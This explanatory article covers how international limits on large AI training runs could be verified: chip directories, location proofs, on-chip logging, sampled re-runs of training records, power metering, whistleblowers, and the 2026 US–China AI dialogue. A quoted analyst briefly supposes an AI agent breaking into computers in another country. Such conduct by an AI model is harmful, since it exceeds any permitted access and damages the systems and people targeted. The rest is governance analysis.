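*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes a check that begins with declarations. Anyone with a large stock of AI chips would declare both the chips and what those chips have computed. The second declaration would include the models, data and code, so its contents would go only into secure computers that reveal very little. The proposal covers work that takes thousands of specialised chips several months, and leaves out gaming computers and small laboratories.

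Chips make more sense to count than electricity, which has many other uses, or code, which takes up almost no space. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which started much of this research, Shavit (2023) noted that fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. He proposed an international directory to track each chip from the factory to its owner and record when the owner sold or scrapped it.

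Inspectors could then account for chips as they do for plutonium, by comparing the number made with the number that still exist or have been destroyed. Suppose factories have made 5 million chips, owners can show inspectors 4.9 million, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of 60,000. Then 40,000 are missing. Plutonium is hard to measure exactly because some of it sticks to the inside of pipes, but chips can be counted one by one. Measurement error therefore cannot explain the gap, though bad paperwork or smuggling might.

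The directory would be missing many chips from the start. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to trace, and smugglers have moved more since. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. By Shavit's figures, about 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed could complete a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, so 5,000 might be too few, though uncomfortably close to enough.

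### Looking for secret sites

The most common objection to any such agreement is that a state could train its model in a secret data centre. Satellites can spot large building projects and waste heat, but Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state could put the chips underground, under water or in a disguised building.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction. The report favours tracking chips from the start over searching for data centres later, mainly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, and a state hiding its training would probably do this. Inspectors might therefore need to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000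 chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to confirm where a chip is. An inspector can visit, count the chips and leave cameras to show that none have been removed. Or the chip can prove its location remotely by answering a message from a nearby server with a reply signed using a secret key. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. However, anyone who extracts the key can answer from a computer beside the server while the chip is on another continent.

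American lawmakers have taken an interest in this second method for a different purpose. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location check before companies export them. The check would help catch smugglers, but it would not show what a chip was computing. It would also not cover chips that stay in the United States, so China would be unlikely to accept it as an arrangement between equals.

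Tracking chips works well against secret sites as long as every advanced chip factory is known. Shavit expected governments to detect new factories by following sales of the specialised machines that print circuits onto chips. A state that learned to build those machines itself could avoid this detection. It would still have to hide a factory, a data centre and all their suppliers at once, which is much harder than hiding a warehouse, but governments have hidden large programmes before.

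### Reading what the chips have done

AI chips are easier to count than microbes, but finding out what they are used for is harder, because permitted and forbidden training runs use the same hardware and may differ only in code and data.

In Shavit's solution, software built into the chip would pause it at random moments and copy the part of the model in its memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would store a fingerprint of it, made with a hash function like the ones that protect an agent's log. An inspector would later check the chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering, read the fingerprints and ask the owner for the training records behind them. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each copy.

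Since a large run uses thousands of chips, the inspector needs to find only one of them. Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. An owner of 100,000 chips would need about 60 inspections a year, and an owner of 10 million would need about 6,000. Catching runs near 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 inspections. He thought 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. These figures assume that chipmakers install the software and that nobody can disable it without leaving marks.

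Inspectors could also measure chip use from outside. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. Suppose power meters show that a data centre's chips were busy for 100 million chip-hours in a year, while its declared jobs needed only 70 million. The missing 30 million would be enough for a forbidden run, and the owner would have to explain how they were used.

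This works less well for a whole country. A million chips can provide 8.8 billion chip-hours a year. If the meters and estimates are accurate to within 5%, the error can reach about 440 million chip-hours, enough to hide fifteen such runs. Inspectors at large plutonium plants face the same problem. As at those plants, part of the remedy is to balance the accounts for each data centre separately and often.

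Another approach is to record the data that chips exchange. The most thorough devices would sit between individual chips, but Baker and colleagues point out that this would require redesigning some of the world's fastest networking equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead describes a method that records data at the link between a data centre and the outside world. Everything a group of chips sends or receives from outside must pass through that link, so inspectors have one place to watch. The method supplies raw evidence of how the chips were used, but someone must still test whether that use broke a rule.

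Scher and Thiergart suggest making the forbidden work impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would be fast enough to send answers to users, but much too slow for the constant exchange of updates in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to see any code. The method suits only the chips that a state sets aside for running models, because the rule still permits large training runs that other states know about.

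### Re-running a sample

Once inspectors have a training record, they need to know whether it is genuine. The record contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and copies of the model saved at intervals. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so Shavit adapted a 2021 method called proof of learning, which its inventors had designed to settle who owned a model. It would work roughly like this:

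1. The owner gives the inspectors fingerprints of the complete record, which fixes its contents.
2. The inspectors choose some short stretches at random, each running from one saved copy to the next.
3. The owner loads the data and the earlier copy into a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection.
4. The cluster repeats the stretch and compares its result with the later copy, allowing for small differences because chips never repeat such work exactly.
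5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The owner has to hand over the fingerprints before learning which stretches the inspectors will choose. Otherwise it could prepare good records only for those stretches.

Let f be the share of records that are false and n the number of random checks. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − f, so all n miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is

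1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same chance takes 59 checks if 5% are false and 2,995 if 0.1% are. The total number of records hardly matters, so 299 checks do about as well with 3 million records as with 30,000.

The more computing a state does, the smaller the share it would have to falsify to hide a training run. A million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second all year, perform about 3.2 × 10²⁸ operations. One run of 10²⁶ operations is 0.32% of that. If inspectors divide the year's computing into equal pieces and check pieces at random, they need 944 checks for a 95% chance of examining part of the hidden run. With 10 million chips, they need about 9,400. The number of checks therefore grows with the size of the industry unless the limit rises too.

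The formula also assumes that checks always detect false records, which they might not do at present. Other researchers have constructed fake records that pass the 2021 test, and Shavit left finding a provably secure version to later work. If a check detects only half the fakes, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299. If a state invents a fake that always passes, more checks of the same kind are useless. Inspectors still have an advantage because the state must commit to its records without knowing every test they will face. The IAEA keeps some of its methods secret for the same reason.

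"Trust but verify" does not address chips that a state leaves undeclared. If a state truthfully declares 100,000 chips but trains a forbidden model on undeclared ones, every record the inspectors check will be genuine.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues reviewed the existing research, interviewed 18 experts, and sorted the most promising methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle be enough by itself to verify compliance with the whole rule.

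| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record and sign what they compute | Basic versions exist; secure ones need research and probably new chips | The owner has the chip and may tamper with it |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | Need research; the best need redesigned equipment | Encryption can make the data unreadable |
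| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power and other signals; a trusted cluster re-runs samples | Need research, sensors and trusted clusters | Small violations disappear in the error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff have safe, regular contact with inspectors | Ready to use | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with long precedent | Staff may lie well |
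| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted messages | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the technical approaches they examined needed years of research. The most promising exception was a secure processor that they thought engineers could design and test in less than two years and then attach to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues found that most of the open problems they identified were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Funding has been scarce, and the grants they list for the most closely related research total less than $15 million.

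Security features in the chips have a poor record so far. In 2020 a team that included a graduate student broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop. Intel reported 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in technologies of this type, counting both its own and AMD's. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw built into the hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Layers of verification help because a state that evades one may be caught by another. If a state alters its chips' software so that they report nothing, the chips still draw electricity, and its metered power use won't match its declarations. Tampering with the meters as well takes more people, any of whom might reveal the violation. If each of six layers independently has a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%.

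The layers may not be fully independent, though, because the last three all rely heavily on somebody being disloyal. A small, well-guarded team could defeat all three at once. If they count as one layer, the chance of detection falls to 76%. The regime is also limited by its weakest task. If it catches 95% of cheating in declared data centres but only 20% in secret ones, a rational state that wants to cheat will build a secret one.

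Baker and colleagues are somewhat reassured by how many people know about a large project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google more than 1,200 to Gemini. But Biopreparat stayed secret for years despite its thousands of staff, most of whom did not know its purpose. Engineers on a forbidden training run might likewise believe that their government had given notice of it. The proposed whistleblower programmes partly address this by letting employees see some of their employer's declarations, so that they can recognise a false one. AI may still weaken the protection, since a company that automates its engineering will have fewer people who could talk.

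### Inspectors instead of gadgets

Scher and Thiergart argue that states need not wait for the technology, because physical access can often replace it and inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They think verification of many agreements is likely to be feasible with enough political will, even if governments need it very soon. Baker and colleagues also regard whistleblower programmes as ready, but they do not think states could be confident in the technical layers without substantial research progress.

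*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) supports the claim that visits are practical. It rates physical inspection "currently deployable", but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. States may still find visits unacceptable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, considers only whether the methods would work technically, not questions of law or national sovereignty.

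These omitted matters would probably decide the outcome, as they did in the INF talks, when Washington backed away from inspections at any site. If access for inspectors replaces immature technology, diplomats have to solve the problem instead of engineers, and they may find it no easier. An inspector who counts 50,000 chips also can't tell from the count what they computed last month.

The simple methods are still worth having for a rule that requires only notice. Visits, cameras and a chip directory could establish fairly well how many chips each state has and where they are, and interviews and whistleblowers would give some evidence of what the chips were doing. These methods would be weak protection against a state determined to cheat, but that state would gain only a few months of secrecy. A ban on large training runs would need much stronger verification, because breaking it could give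 one state a lasting lead.

All these designs assume that a state wants to appear compliant. Shavit says so, and adds that refusing to cooperate would itself be a sign of guilt, but suspicion alone did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

### When the same model needs less compute

Limits on compute also go out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the requirement halves every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and its developer could then train it without telling anyone.

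States could lower the limit to match, but then many more companies would have to declare their work. A hidden run would also be an eighth of its former size, so inspectors would need about eight times as many checks, even if the number of chips stayed the same. Eventually the limit would cover training on hardware that ordinary people own. Shavit rejects monitoring at that level on ethical grounds.

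Baker and colleagues concede that verification probably cannot keep a given ability out of reach forever. For them, its purpose is to monitor the newest and most capable models, so that governments can understand what those models can do and prepare defences before everyone has them. If preparing defences took too long, states could slow the growth of computing power by limiting chip production, at considerable cost. This argument is convincing for a notice rule, which is meant to give early warning, but much weaker for a permanent ban. Even early warning has a limit, because once a model exists, someone can copy it and run it on hardware that no inspector monitors.

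### Secrets and suspect equipment

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is severe here, because inspectors must examine what is most worth stealing. The trusted cluster is meant to reduce this trade-off. The inspecting state supplies and guards the machines so that it can believe the result, while the inspected state guards the doors and cables so that it knows how much information gets out.

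If the cluster outputs only "pass" or "fail", it leaks very little. A thousand such results amount to 125 bytes, far too little to steal a model made of a trillion numbers, which fills about two terabytes. A cleverly chosen test might still reveal something about the model's design. The other declarations are less sensitive. A list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their missile bases.

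The inspected state may also suspect the equipment, as Soviet officials did with the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk. A device attached to every chip in a data centre would be far more alarming. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Each side would have similar worries about any verification device the other had made.

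Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same simple, published design, watch its manufacture, take random samples apart and keep the devices off the internet. They consider this possible but difficult. It is still easier than trusting the AI chips themselves, which are far more complicated and come from companies that compete on speed. The fingerprinting method from 2026 is meant to avoid part of the problem, since it does not need a processor that both sides trust.

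Some proposals go further and would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a licence showing that their owner was obeying the rules. This would enforce the agreement as well as verify it. It would also let whoever issued the licences switch off a rival's data centres during a crisis, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such shutdown. Even then, it is hard to imagine either the United States or China agreeing to the scheme.

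### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have started to talk about AI, though not yet about limits. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, and by late September prominent figures in technology and politics had been calling for stricter rules for weeks, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

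China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue that month as part of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit a few days later, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The announced terms include no limit on training, no declarations and no inspections.

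The incident channel could still be useful. It resembles the message centres that the United States and the Soviet Union used for missile notifications, and would give each side a dated statement to compare with what it already knew. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests the channel might cover an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He points out that both governments would first need laws requiring their own companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. California's difficulty in defining an incident suggests this could take a while.

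On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that on 16 November the incident channel was still not working and officials were contacting one another directly. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue.

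Meanwhile, the United States was tightening its chip policy. On 15 November the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The same day, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain. The declaration did not name China, but China's foreign ministry criticised "exclusive groupings" in response.

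Export controls both help and hinder verification. They keep most advanced chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to inspections. But a country that cannot buy the chips has little reason to let anyone count the ones it has, and good reason to hide any it smuggled in. Shavit suggested in 2023 that China could accept checks on how it used American chips in exchange for the United States selling it more of them. Washington would have to trust the checks enough to give up part of its lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
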